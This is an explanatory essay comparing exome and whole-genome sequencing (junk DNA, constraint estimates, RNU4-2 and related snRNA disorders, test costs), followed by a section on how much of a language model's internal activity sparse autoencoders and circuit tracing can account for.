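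The 80 percent and the quarter measure different things. The plant figure compares only non-coding DNA, while the model's count for the real genome includes the starting points of ordinary genes. The plant experiment is better evidence than a prediction because it measured transcription in cells, but it is unfinished.

Even if most human transcription exceeds the background, it need not be useful. Adey and colleagues suggested that selection might have favored it, or that mutations might create starting points for transcription more often than chance would. Ganley told Cai (2026), in *“Dark” or “Junk”?*, that it would be very hard to tell these explanations apart for any particular transcript. Selection could also favor the act of transcription itself, for example because it knocks proteins off the DNA, in which case most of the RNA's sequence wouldn't matter. Moran replied in a Sandwalk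 (2026) post that most of these RNAs are scarce, that cells quickly break them down, and that the DNA they are copied from isn't conserved.

### How much of the genome selection preserves

A comparison of the human and mouse genomes in 2002 suggested that about 5 percent of human DNA is constrained, and estimates have risen since. The comparison missed some functional human DNA because enhancers and other control sequences are gained and lost as species evolve. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014) reached its higher estimate by allowing for this turnover, which it found was fastest in the genes for long non-coding RNAs.

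The same study found about 70 million constrained letters that were more than 50 letters from any known coding sequence, untranslated end or long non-coding RNA, and from any of ENCODE's open or protein-binding sites. These letters, some of which may lie in introns, make up more than a quarter of all the constrained DNA. ENCODE's maps of open and protein-bound DNA therefore missed a good deal of constrained DNA, in addition to including a great deal that is not constrained.

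In 2023 Matthew Christmas and colleagues compared 240 placental mammals and estimated that at least 10.7 percent of the human genome is constrained. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, explains that the project left out birds and fish because mammals also have functional DNA that those animals lack, although including them would have helped to find the most conserved DNA. An earlier version of the estimate was about 13 percent, according to *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*. At the end of 2025, Moran was still using a round figure of 10 percent.

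However, biologists can't identify most of these letters. Even with 240 species, only 3.53 percent of the genome passed a statistical test for constraint when each letter was tested separately. The larger figure, like the one from the mouse comparison, is a statistical estimate of the total.

Looking for constraint can also miss DNA that matters. Comparing mammals reveals little about functions that only primates have and almost nothing about functions that only humans have. A binding site can also disappear while another appears nearby and does the same job, so the enhancer survives but its sequence doesn't line up between species. One site where the BCL11A protein binds to help shut off fetal hemoglobin is connected to the treatment of sickle cell disease, yet it shows virtually no constraint across mammals. Kellis and colleagues say this is partly because only primates switch off their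 gamma-globin genes in adulthood.

Comparing primates with one another recovers some of these losses. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* found control sequences that selection has preserved only in primates. In living people, the genes these sequences appear to control have fewer disabling mutations than expected, which suggests that the genes are important.

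Mattick and Dinger's more basic objection was that estimates of constraint usually take old repeats as their example of useless DNA, so if many of those repeats do something, the benchmark is wrong and the estimate is too low. Kellis and colleagues reported that other benchmarks and corrections gave estimates of 12 to 15 percent, and that studies of human populations suggested another 4 to 11 percent was under selection only in more recent lineages. Adding the two highest figures probably counts some DNA twice, but even the resulting 26 percent would leave about three-quarters of the genome as junk.

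### What this means for the plan to sequence genes first

Brenner was therefore largely right that most of the genome is junk, but much of what matters does lie outside coding DNA, as the people who wanted the whole genome sequenced had argued. If selection preserves about 10 percent of the genome, that is about 300 million letters. Coding DNA makes up 1 to 1.5 percent, or 30 million to 45 million letters, so even if every one of those mattered, they would be only a tenth to a seventh of the DNA that selection preserves.

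This conclusion doesn't depend much on who is right about ENCODE. If selection preserves 5 percent of the genome, the 2002 figure, coding DNA would still be less than a third of the preserved share. If it preserves 26 percent, coding DNA would be about a twentieth. The higher the functional share, the more functional DNA a genes-only plan would have left out.

Sequencing coding DNA still yielded more constrained letters for the money. If 10 percent of the genome is constrained and 1.2 percent is coding, about one non-coding letter in 11 is constrained. At Gilbert's price of a dollar a letter, each constrained letter would have cost about $11 to read in non-coding DNA and little more than a dollar in coding DNA. Once the price had fallen to 9 cents a letter, a constrained non-coding letter cost about a dollar to read, roughly what a coding one would have cost in 1986.

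## Sequencing only the coding regions of patients, 2009 to 2026

By 2009 anyone could look up the human genome sequence, but it did not show which mutations a particular patient carried. To find those, a laboratory had to sequence the patient's own DNA. With every patient, geneticists therefore faced the same choice as in the 1980s, between sequencing the whole genome and sequencing only the genes. Many sequenced only the exome, which is all the coding DNA in a genome.

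### Capturing the exome

The laboratory first has to separate the exons from the other 98 or 99 percent of the DNA. *Mutation of the Melastatin-Related Cation Channel, TRPM3*, a study of an inherited eye disease, describes the usual steps. Sound waves break the patient's DNA into pieces of 150 to 200 letters, and heat separates the strands. Technicians then add RNA probes of about 120 letters that match known exons. Each probe sticks to its exon and carries biotin, a vitamin that binds tightly to a protein on the surface of magnetic beads. A magnet pulls out the beads with the exons attached, and a machine sequences the captured DNA. *Exome Sequencing of a Multigenerational Human Pedigree* (Hedges, Burges and colleagues, 2009) tested an early version of this method that targeted about 33 million letters in some 180,000 exons.

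Unlike a cDNA library, an exome does not depend on which tissue the sample came from. Nearly every cell has all the exons, so a blood sample can reveal a mutation in a gene that only the brain uses. But exome sequencing depends on the whole-genome project, because manufacturers can design the probes only after someone has sequenced the genome and found the genes in it.

The laboratory reads each exon many times. People have two copies of most chromosomes, and a mutation on one copy appears in only about half the reads, so a few reads could easily miss it. Even with this repetition, an exome takes much less reading than a genome. A Japanese laboratory now reads about 9 billion letters for an exome, compared with about 100 billion for a genome read 32 times.

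In one of the first tests, in 2009, Ng and colleagues sequenced the exomes of 12 people, according to *Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Critically Ill Infants and Children*, a 2025 review. Eight were healthy, and four had Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, which severely deforms the joints from birth. Geneticists already knew that mutations in the muscle gene *MYH3* cause the syndrome, so the group could check whether exome sequencing would find the right gene, and it did. The group then sequenced the exomes of two siblings and two unrelated patients with Miller syndrome, whose cause was unknown, and in 2010 identified the gene responsible as *DHODH*. According to *Exome Sequencing in Fetuses with Structural Malformations*, this was the first time anyone had discovered the cause of an inherited disease by sequencing exomes, and within a few years researchers had found at least a hundred more disease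 genes this way.

Tracing a disease with DNA markers required large families. With exomes, researchers could look for a gene in which a few unrelated patients all had a rare change, so they could study diseases too rare or too severe to run through large families.

### The claim that 85 percent of disease mutations are coding

People who recommend exome sequencing often cite the share of disease-causing mutations found in the exome. *Clinical genomics and precision medicine* states without qualification that the exome is only 1 to 2 percent of the genome but holds 85 percent of the mutations that cause genetic diseases. The review of exomes in fetuses limits the claim to about 85 percent of the mutations behind *known* genetic disorders.

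The figure describes a catalog of mutations that researchers had found. *Hunting human disease genes*, a 2013 review, justifies sequencing the exome on the ground that the vast majority of mutations identified by positional cloning disrupt coding sequence. Positional cloning is the marker method that led to the Huntington's gene. Once researchers had a region to search, they usually started with the exons. If a family's mutation was in an enhancer, they found nothing to add to the catalog. Coding mutations are also easier to recognize, since anyone who knows the genetic code can see when a changed letter cuts a protein short.

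A bias like this can have a large effect. Suppose 60 percent of disease mutations are coding, and researchers are four times as likely to find a coding mutation as a non-coding one. The catalog would then hold 240 coding mutations (60 × 4) for every 40 non-coding ones, making it 86 percent coding. Nobody knows the real numbers, but researchers can't tell from the catalog alone whether the true share is 60 percent or 85 percent.

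Exome sequencing then added to the bias toward protein-coding genes. In *Mutations in the U4 snRNA gene RNU4-2*, Greene, Thys and colleagues (2024) counted 1,427 genes firmly linked to intellectual disability, of which all but nine code for proteins. They attributed this partly to the largest studies having sequenced exomes, which usually leave out non-coding genes.

Still, the claim is probably right that disease mutations are concentrated in coding DNA. Even if the true figure were 60 percent, coding DNA would contain about 40 times as many of them as expected from its size. When one enhancer is lost, others often compensate, as the mouse experiments showed, whereas a broken protein often has no substitute.

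### Families whose earlier tests found nothing

A better way to measure what exomes miss is to sequence the whole genomes of patients whom earlier tests failed to diagnose. In the largest such study, *Genome Sequencing for Diagnosing Rare Diseases* (2024), Wojcik and colleagues sequenced 744 families with many different suspected genetic diseases, and then another 78 families at an independent clinic in Germany.

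The group diagnosed 218 of the 744 families, or 29 percent, according to the 2025 review. For 61 families, about 8 percent of the total, the diagnosis required whole-genome sequencing. In Germany, six of 18 diagnoses required it, also about 8 percent of the families tested.

Nearly three-quarters of the new diagnoses in the main group did not depend on reading the whole genome. Other studies suggest why the earlier tests had missed them. *Genome sequencing reveals the impact of pseudoexons in rare genetic disease* reported diagnoses for 54 of 353 unsolved families, but in 14 of the 54 the earlier test had already detected the responsible mutation. In *Whole exome and genome sequencing in mendelian disorders*, genome sequencing diagnosed 13 of 38 families about two years after exome sequencing had failed to, and all 13 diagnoses involved well-characterized disease genes. Some of the apparent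 advantage of genome sequencing comes from looking at cases again later, when geneticists know more.

Only some of the 61 diagnoses were due to non-coding DNA. Boston Children's Hospital's *Making genome sequencing a first-line test in rare disease* lists mutations deep in non-coding regions, small insertions and deletions, reversed or repeated segments in coding genes, and complex rearrangements of chromosomes. Exome sequencing detects large rearrangements poorly because the breaks often fall between the exons, where there are no reads. Non-coding DNA therefore explained the disease in fewer than 8 percent of families.

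The proportion of new diagnoses that need a genome depends a lot on how thoroughly someone has searched the exome first. *Whole-Genome Sequencing in Diagnostics of Selected Slovenian Undiagnosed Patients* reports six diagnoses among 30 selected patients with negative exomes, all from mutations that exome sequencing could not have detected. In *Structural and non-coding variants increase the diagnostic yield*, researchers studied 122 patients who had already had narrower tests, using software designed to find unusual mutations. Rearrangements, mutations that disrupt splicing and mutations deep in introns contributed to 20 of the 47 cases they considered solved.

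Exome and genome sequencing differ little in how often they lead to a diagnosis when doctors use either from the start. *Whole genome sequencing diagnostic yield for paediatric patients* combined 39 studies of children and found that genome sequencing led to a diagnosis in 38.6 percent of cases and exome sequencing in 37.8 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for the usual tests. The abstract describes the yield for genomes as significantly higher, but the margins of error for genomes and exomes overlap almost completely. *From Single Cells to Diagnosis*, a review from August 2026, puts the advantage of genomes at 4 to 10 percent.

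These comparisons probably understate the diagnostic information in a whole genome. According to the study of 122 patients, laboratories often sequence an entire genome and then analyze only its coding regions or a list of known genes. These laboratories pay to sequence the non-coding DNA but will diagnose hardly anyone from it.

### RNU4-2

In 2024 two groups found that mutations in a non-coding gene of 141 letters cause one of the most common genetic disorders of brain development. The gene, *RNU4-2*, makes an RNA called U4, which is part of the spliceosome, the machine that cuts introns out of RNA. U4 pairs with another RNA, U6, and helps position it to recognize where an intron begins.

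Both groups used the 100,000 Genomes Project, which had sequenced British patients with rare diseases and many of their relatives. Greene and colleagues published first, on May 31. They tested 41,132 non-coding genes, comparing rare variants in 5,529 unrelated people with intellectual disability with those in 46,401 other participants. They began by giving each gene a 1 percent chance of being involved. The comparison raised that probability to close to 100 percent for *RNU4-2*, and no other gene reached 50 percent.

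In *De novo variants in the RNU4-2 snRNA cause a frequent neurodevelopmental syndrome*, the other group, Chen, Dawes and colleagues (2024), found the same mutation, an extra letter at one point in the gene, in 38 patients whose parents did not have it. A wider search brought the total to 46 of the project's 8,841 undiagnosed patients with disorders of brain development. None of the 33,122 unaffected people or the 21,817 patients with other kinds of disease had the extra letter.

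The extra letter falls within a stretch of 18 letters that hardly varies among healthy people. In the UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British volunteers, Chen and colleagues found only 26 percent of the possible single-letter changes in this stretch, compared with a median of 78 percent across the rest of the gene. Natural selection evidently removes changes there. They also searched other collections and found 115 patients with mutations in the 18 letters, more than three-quarters of whom had the same insertion.

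The disorder is usually severe. All 49 patients for whom Chen and colleagues had detailed records had delayed development. Most could not speak, and about three-quarters had seizures. Blood cells from five patients cut RNA at unusual places, with an average of 8.8 abnormal events at the starts of introns, compared with 0.7 in other people. A slight shift in U6's position would be expected to cause this pattern.

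Chen and colleagues found *RNU4-2* mutations in 60 of 8,841 undiagnosed patients. To estimate how common the disorder is, they also had to allow for patients who already had a diagnosis. If earlier tests had solved 40 percent of all cases, the 8,841 came from about 14,735 patients, of whom 60 is 0.4 percent. Greene and colleagues got a similar figure from patients who had less screening before the National Health Service sequenced them. *RNU4-2* accounted for 21 of these 5,527 patients, and only *MECP2* accounted for more, with 24.

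Exome kits do not include *RNU4-2*, but a little untargeted DNA always gets through the capture step, so Chen and colleagues checked whether exomes had detected the insertion by chance. Twenty-two people known to have the insertion had also had their exomes sequenced in an earlier project, and the exomes missed it in all 22. Twenty of the exomes contained no reads from the gene, and the other two contained one read each, both showing the normal sequence.

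A cDNA catalog would probably have missed the gene too, since U4 has no run of A's at its end. But biologists had known since the 1980s that U4 helps remove introns, so Bernard Davis, who wanted to sequence only DNA with a known function, would have had good reason to include it. The exome kits left it out because their designers selected DNA that codes for protein, which is an easier rule to apply than Davis's.

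### Other small RNA genes

Once researchers knew what to look for, they found more genes like *RNU4-2*. In 2025 *Analysis of R-loop forming regions identifies RNU2-2 and RNU5B-1* added two, with 27 patients for the first and nine for the second. In these patients, as with *RNU4-2*, a mutation in one copy of the gene was enough to cause disease.

In March 2026 two groups reported that *RNU2-2* also causes a recessive disorder, in which both copies of the gene are faulty. *Biallelic variants in RNU2-2 cause a remarkably frequent developmental and epileptic encephalopathy* (Jackson, Blakes and colleagues, 2026) identified 84 patients, most of them with severe epilepsy. In the 100,000 Genomes Project, 31 families had the disorder, compared with nine for the next most common recessive disorder of brain development. *Systematic analysis of snRNA genes* (Leitão, Santini and colleagues, 2026) searched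 a French collection of 34,329 patients and concluded that *RNU2-2* disorders were nearly as common as the one caused by *RNU4-2*.

Jackson and colleagues give several reasons why nobody had noticed such a common disease. Exome kits leave the gene out. An older version of the reference genome also lacked a set of nearly identical genes, so computers assigned reads from those genes to *RNU2-2*, which obscured its mutations. Databases had also listed *RNU2-2* as a pseudogene, one of the broken gene copies that Susumu Ohno had first called junk DNA. But *RNU2-2* works, and other supposed pseudogenes may too. Leitão and colleagues identified 200 genes for small RNAs of this type that might be functional, 147 of which were listed as pseudogenes in databases.

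In April 2026 another group described 38 patients with a recessive disorder caused by mutations elsewhere in *RNU4-2* (*Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2*). The three genes total 448 letters of DNA, and by Jackson and colleagues' count they together explain 118 of 7,968 previously unsolved patients in the 100,000 Genomes Project, or 1.5 percent.

*RNU4-2* accounts for a large number of patients for such a short gene, but more than 98 percent of the previously unsolved cases remain unsolved. Chen and colleagues tested 28 small RNA genes that are active in the brain and found no other convincing new candidate, although their test could easily have missed a rarer cause.

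### What each test costs

In Japan, an exome typically costs about $200 and a genome about $400, according to *Whole-genome discovery of pathogenic snRNA variants and efficient extended-exome screening* (Nakano, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026). In Germany in 2024, a genome cost about two and a half times as much as an exome, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

An exome needs about a tenth as much sequencing as a genome but costs half as much, presumably because much of the price now comes from preparing the sample and capturing the exons. In 1988 the National Research Council predicted that selecting DNA would eventually cost more than sequencing all of it. Sequencing has become far cheaper since then, but this has not happened yet.

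The better buy depends on what limits the doctor. A clinic with $40,000 and a long waiting list can sequence 200 exomes or 100 genomes. At the diagnostic rates from the 39 studies of children, the exomes would diagnose about 76 patients and the genomes about 39. Even if genomes solved another 10 percent of cases, they would diagnose only about 49. Brenner's advice to do the important things first still holds for such a clinic.

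The answer changes if every patient without a diagnosis from exome sequencing then has their whole genome sequenced. At a yield of 38 percent, 62 percent of patients would need the second test, and the average cost would be $200 + 0.62 × $400, or $448, compared with $400 for starting with the genome. At these prices, sequencing the exome first saves money only if its yield is above 50 percent.

After finding mutations in small RNA genes in 19 of 1,578 unsolved patients, Nakano and colleagues added probes for 50 such genes to an ordinary exome kit. The new probes cover 7,399 letters of DNA and cost about $7 per patient. Two of the 19 patients had mutations in a gene that ordinary kits already capture because it overlaps a coding gene. Using the extra probes on all 1,578 patients would therefore have cost about $11,000 and found 17 patients whom an ordinary exome would have missed, or about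 $650 for each. By comparison, if sequencing the whole genome costs an extra $200 per patient and solves another 8 percent of cases, each additional solved case costs about $2,500.

This makes a good case for an exome with a few additions, but whole-genome sequencing had to reveal *RNU4-2* and its relatives before anyone could choose those additions. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories will have to keep updating the probes, citing *RNU2-2*, which an older list would have left out as a pseudogene.

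### Letters that nobody can interpret yet

The best argument for sequencing only the exome is that doctors can't do much with most of the rest of the genome. *Diagnosing rare diseases after the exome* estimates that each person has about 30,000 rare variants across the genome. Nearly all of them are harmless, and most lie in non-coding DNA, where there is no genetic code to show what a changed letter does. Even with *RNU2-2*, Jackson and colleagues expect clinical guidelines to class many of their patients' mutations as of uncertain significance, which would leave many families with the right gene on their report but no firm diagnosis.

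One way to interpret a variant is to check whether healthy people have it, which requires many genomes. The UK Biobank also sequenced coding DNA first. *Exome sequencing and analysis of 454,787 UK Biobank participants* (Backman, Li and colleagues, 2021) appeared nearly four years before *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2025). *Whole-genome sequencing in 333,100 individuals* reports that the first 150,000 genomes revealed 40 times as many variants per person as the exomes, and it links rare non-coding variants to height. Chen and colleagues needed whole genomes to find that 18 letters of *RNU4-2* hardly vary.

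Researchers can also predict a mutation's effect from the sequence. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Google DeepMind published in January 2026. AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA and predicts, in many cases letter by letter, where transcription starts, which DNA is open, which proteins bind to it, how the cell splices the RNA and how active the genes are. To assess a mutation, researchers run the model on the sequence with and without the mutation and compare the predictions. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best earlier models in nearly all of 26 tests of predicting mutations' effects.

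These tests measure how well the model predicts molecular changes, which isn't enough for a diagnosis because a mutation can alter a gene's activity without making anyone ill. *AlphaGenome*, a commentary from March 2026, adds that effects on splicing in particular tissues remain difficult to predict. A million letters is just enough to include both *SHH* and its limb enhancer, but some conserved elements lie further than that from any known gene. The model would probably also have been little help with *RNU4-2*. It predicts how a mutation affects the DNA and RNA around it, whereas the extra letter in U4 causes harm by changing how cells splice the RNA of other genes across the genome.

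A genome that nobody can fully interpret today may still help the patient later. Rami Abou Jamra, a geneticist who worked on the German part of Wojcik's study, told Medical Xpress that laboratories can easily re-examine stored genomes as researchers discover new disease mutations. Greene and colleagues found the first patients with *RNU4-2* mutations this way, initially identifying 34 undiagnosed patients whose genomes were already on file. A patient with only an exome would have needed another test.

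## How much of a neural network interpretability methods account for

A patient's whole genome sequence includes many letters that nobody can interpret yet. Researchers who study the inside of an AI model are in a similar position. They can record any number the model computes, but they have to choose which ones to explain, because a large model computes far more numbers than anyone could examine one at a time.

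### Neurons and features

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These lists pass through a stack of attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token with large sets of simple units called neurons. Each layer adds its results to the lists, and the model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's internal activity.

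A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to study a network's activity neuron by neuron, the obvious approach. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that one likely reason is superposition, meaning that models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

Suppose a model has only one number to store two concepts, "this text is in French" and "this text mentions a dog". It can store the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one. A later layer can then read each concept by ignoring values of the opposite sign. This fails only when both concepts apply at once. If each applies independently to one token in 100, both apply to one token in 10,000. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that the loss from such sharing vanishes as the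 concepts become rarer, provided that the later layer can ignore values of one sign.

A model can store a concept as a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across a list of thousands of numbers. Interpretability researchers call such a direction a feature. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that barely overlap. Each neuron contributes to many features, so looking at one neuron shows a mixture of them.

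### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody knows in advance which directions a model uses. To find them, researchers record the model's activity on a large amount of text and train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild it from a list of features. The autoencoder takes in the activity *x* at one token and gives each feature on its list a strength *a*, which is zero or positive. It then multiplies each feature's direction *d* by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant *b*:

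*x̂* = *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the directions, the constant and the rule for assigning strengths to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*a*₁|*d*₁| + *a*₂|*d*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, with λ setting its weight. Training therefore favors using a feature only where it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds. This keeps the number of active features small enough for a person to look at them. Some newer designs drop the penalty and allow a fixed number of features per token.

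Neither term rewards features for being meaningful to people, though many of them are. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial AI model from Anthropic. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, but fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When they held that feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

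An autoencoder may lack a feature for a concept that the model uses, or it may fail to reconstruct part of the model's activity. A missing feature may cause little reconstruction error, because other features can together represent the same concept. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City.

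### Concepts without a feature of their own

Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the boroughs of London. To see whether each borough had a feature, Templeton and colleagues gave the model text that mentioned it and took the five most active features. They had Claude describe what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description identified the borough. Even in the largest list of features, they found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

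The researchers also tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training text. Well-known elements almost always had one, and obscure elements did not. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. In the 34-million list, about 65 percent of the features never became active in a test on 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working features. The even-chance frequency for that list was therefore a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens to have the same chance, the list would need roughly a billion working features.

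Biologists who picked cDNA clones at random faced nearly the same threshold. By the sampling formula, *N* clones give an even chance of finding a message that makes up 0.69/*N* of the library, which is also slightly below one in *N*. Biologists missed rare messages by chance, whereas an autoencoder may process a rare concept many times in training and still not give it a feature. The number of features is limited, and a feature reduces the average error more if it represents a common concept. Collecting more text would therefore not help unless the number of features also grew.

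Templeton and colleagues thought their lists of features were probably orders of magnitude too short, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model did. They also had no estimate of the total number of features and did not know how they would recognize a complete list. People who collected gene tags had the same difficulty until they had a genome to check against.

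A longer list can also split old features instead of adding new ones. The 1-million list had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million list had two, and the 34-million list had 11. These may be real distinctions that the model makes, but they need not be. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues generated artificial activity with exactly two underlying features. A list of 1,000 features scored better on the combined error and penalty than the best list of two. So the number of features in a list, like the number of tag groups in a database, can be much larger than the number of distinct things they represent.

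A fairer test of completeness needs a model whose concepts researchers already know. Karvonen and colleagues used small models trained on the moves of chess games. These models have to track the board to predict legal moves. The researchers measured how well single features identified each property of the board, and the best lists scored 0.48, where 1 is perfect. Probes, which are simple detectors trained for one named property at a time, scored 0.98 on the same activity. When the researchers combined features to rebuild the board, the lists scored 0.85, which suggests that they had kept most of the information but often had no single feature for a given property.

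An autoencoder can also reconstruct most of the activity it is trained on while missing almost all the directions that produced it, so a respectable reconstruction score does not show that its features are right. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activity from 3,200 known directions and trained autoencoders with room for exactly 3,200 features. Two widely used designs rebuilt about 67 percent of the variation but found only three of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, the same designs found 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. Another design found 99.9 percent when all directions were equally common, so the failure is not inevitable.

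Readable descriptions are not a reliable check either. In some autoencoders, Korznikov's group froze either the directions or the rule for assigning strengths at random starting values. In others, they let the directions move only a little. They trained everything else on a real model's activity. On a standard test of whether a description in words predicts when a feature will be active, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones.

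### The activity that the features do not rebuild

Researchers usually measure reconstruction by the share of variance explained. They add up the squared reconstruction errors over many tokens, divide by the total squared deviation of the activity from its average, and subtract the result from one. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders explained at least 65 percent of the variance in a single layer of the model.

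Part of the remainder could be features too rare for the list, which a longer list would pick up. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested whether such features explained all of the remainder, using autoencoders that other groups had trained on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They tried to predict each number in the missing activity at a token as a weighted sum of the numbers in the original activity. They fitted this linear rule on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000.

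The rule predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the remainder, depending on the autoencoder. It would have failed if the remainder were random noise. A similar rule predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the remainder's size. Longer lists of features mostly failed on the same tokens as shorter ones. The predictable part of the remainder shrank as the lists grew, as it should if it contained features that longer lists learn. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers, as long as the number of active features did not change.

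Shi and colleagues quote the curve that this group fitted to one layer of Gemma 2 9B, which puts the unexplained share at 0.186 + 2.708*n*^(−0.317) for a list of *n* features. That is 31 percent for 16,000 features, 22 percent for a million, and 19 percent for a billion. The last figure extrapolates far beyond any list that anyone had tested, and the floor of 18.6 percent applies to this kind of autoencoder at this level of sparsity. A different method might do better, but the curve gives little reason to expect that longer lists alone will account for everything.

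One possible reason is that some activity isn't sparse. If variation is spread evenly over thousands of directions, a method that can use only about 60 at a time must miss nearly all of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealized autoencoder whose directions are all at right angles. If *K* features can be active at once and the variation has *k* dimensions, the share recovered is at most about *K* log *k*/*k*, which goes to zero as *k* grows. The same autoencoder easily finds a strong signal along a single direction. It is unknown how much of a real model's activity is spread evenly over many directions.

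Engels and colleagues also tested whether the remainder affects the model's predictions. Replacing a model's activity with the autoencoder's version makes the model's predictions worse. Adding back either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the remainder improved them roughly in proportion to the size of the part restored. So the model uses the activity that the features leave out, including the portion that longer lists of features had not reduced.

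### Circuit tracing

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a method for tracing the steps. The method uses a substitute for the model in which features replace the neurons. This substitute is built with a cross-layer transcoder, which takes the activity going into the MLPs and approximates their output using sparse features that can contribute to any later layer. An ordinary autoencoder, by contrast, rebuilds activity at one point. Researchers can then use the substitute to graph which features activated which others on a given prompt.

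Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. The model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct path also contributed. To check this in the real model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

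The substitute copies the original model only roughly. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best substitute, with 10 million features, had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. This excluded the easiest tokens, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. The average reconstruction error was 11.5 percent for this model and 21.7 percent for Haiku. Even a modest error in each layer can change the answer, because errors in earlier layers carry into later ones.

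The researchers therefore correct the substitute separately for each prompt. Wherever its output differs from that of the real MLPs, they add the difference back and show it in the graph as an error node. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because it includes this unexplained activity. An error node affects later steps, but the graph doesn't show what causes it, and nobody can say what it represents.

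Ameisen and colleagues measured how much the graphs depended on error nodes in two ways. When they weighted the inputs to each node by the node's importance, 80 percent of the influence came from features or the prompt. When they followed whole paths from the prompt to the answer, 61 percent of the influence came through paths with no error node. The second figure is lower because a single error node anywhere on a path rules out the whole path. The average path had 2.3 steps, and if each step had an 80 percent chance of being free of error nodes, 0.8^2.3, or about 60 percent, of paths would contain none. At the same rate, only about 11 percent of ten-step paths would contain none, so an explanation with many steps needs very good coverage at each one.

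Even a graph with no error nodes could be wrong, since the substitute model might produce the right activity through different computations. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the substitute and original models and comparing the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over more layers.

The graphs also leave out how the model computes attention. The method copies the original model's attention on each prompt and treats it as fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" without showing that the model attended to it because the word "Aunt" came before it. *Circuit Tracing* reports many prompts on which this omission makes the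 graphs essentially useless. The omission does not lower the 61 or the 80 percent. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes the method as keeping the original attention.

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own rough judgment about prompts they picked, so it doesn't mean they could explain a quarter of what Haiku does. They added that even where they succeeded, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

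### Explained activity and explained behavior

In September 2026, Shi and colleagues collected the published figures for unexplained activity. The latest figures for Anthropic's commercial models were still from 2024 and 2025. Shi and colleagues warned that shares of variance, paths and prompts measure different things, so no one can convert one into another or average them.

Even two shares of variance may not be comparable. In many language models, a few activations become enormous at certain tokens, often the first in a text. These values help to steer attention, but they can be much the same whatever the text says. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that, in ten openly available models, these values put between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can get a very high score just by reconstructing that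 direction.

The autoencoders rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error fell in the other directions. If *w* is the share of variance along the dominant direction, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about the total unexplained share divided by 1 − *w*. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, *w* was 97 percent and the autoencoder explained 99.6 percent of the total variance. It therefore left 0.4/3, or about 13 percent, of the rest unexplained, close to the measured 14 percent. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the rest unexplained.

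Across the models, standard autoencoders left 12 to 33 percent of the activity outside the dominant direction unexplained. These are among the most careful figures of 2026, but the autoencoders had only four times as many features as the activity has dimensions, and larger ones would probably explain more. Delisle and Tan also trained autoencoders on activity from which they had removed the dominant direction. This cut Qwen's 33 percent by about a third, but results for the other models they tested improved by less than 5 percent.

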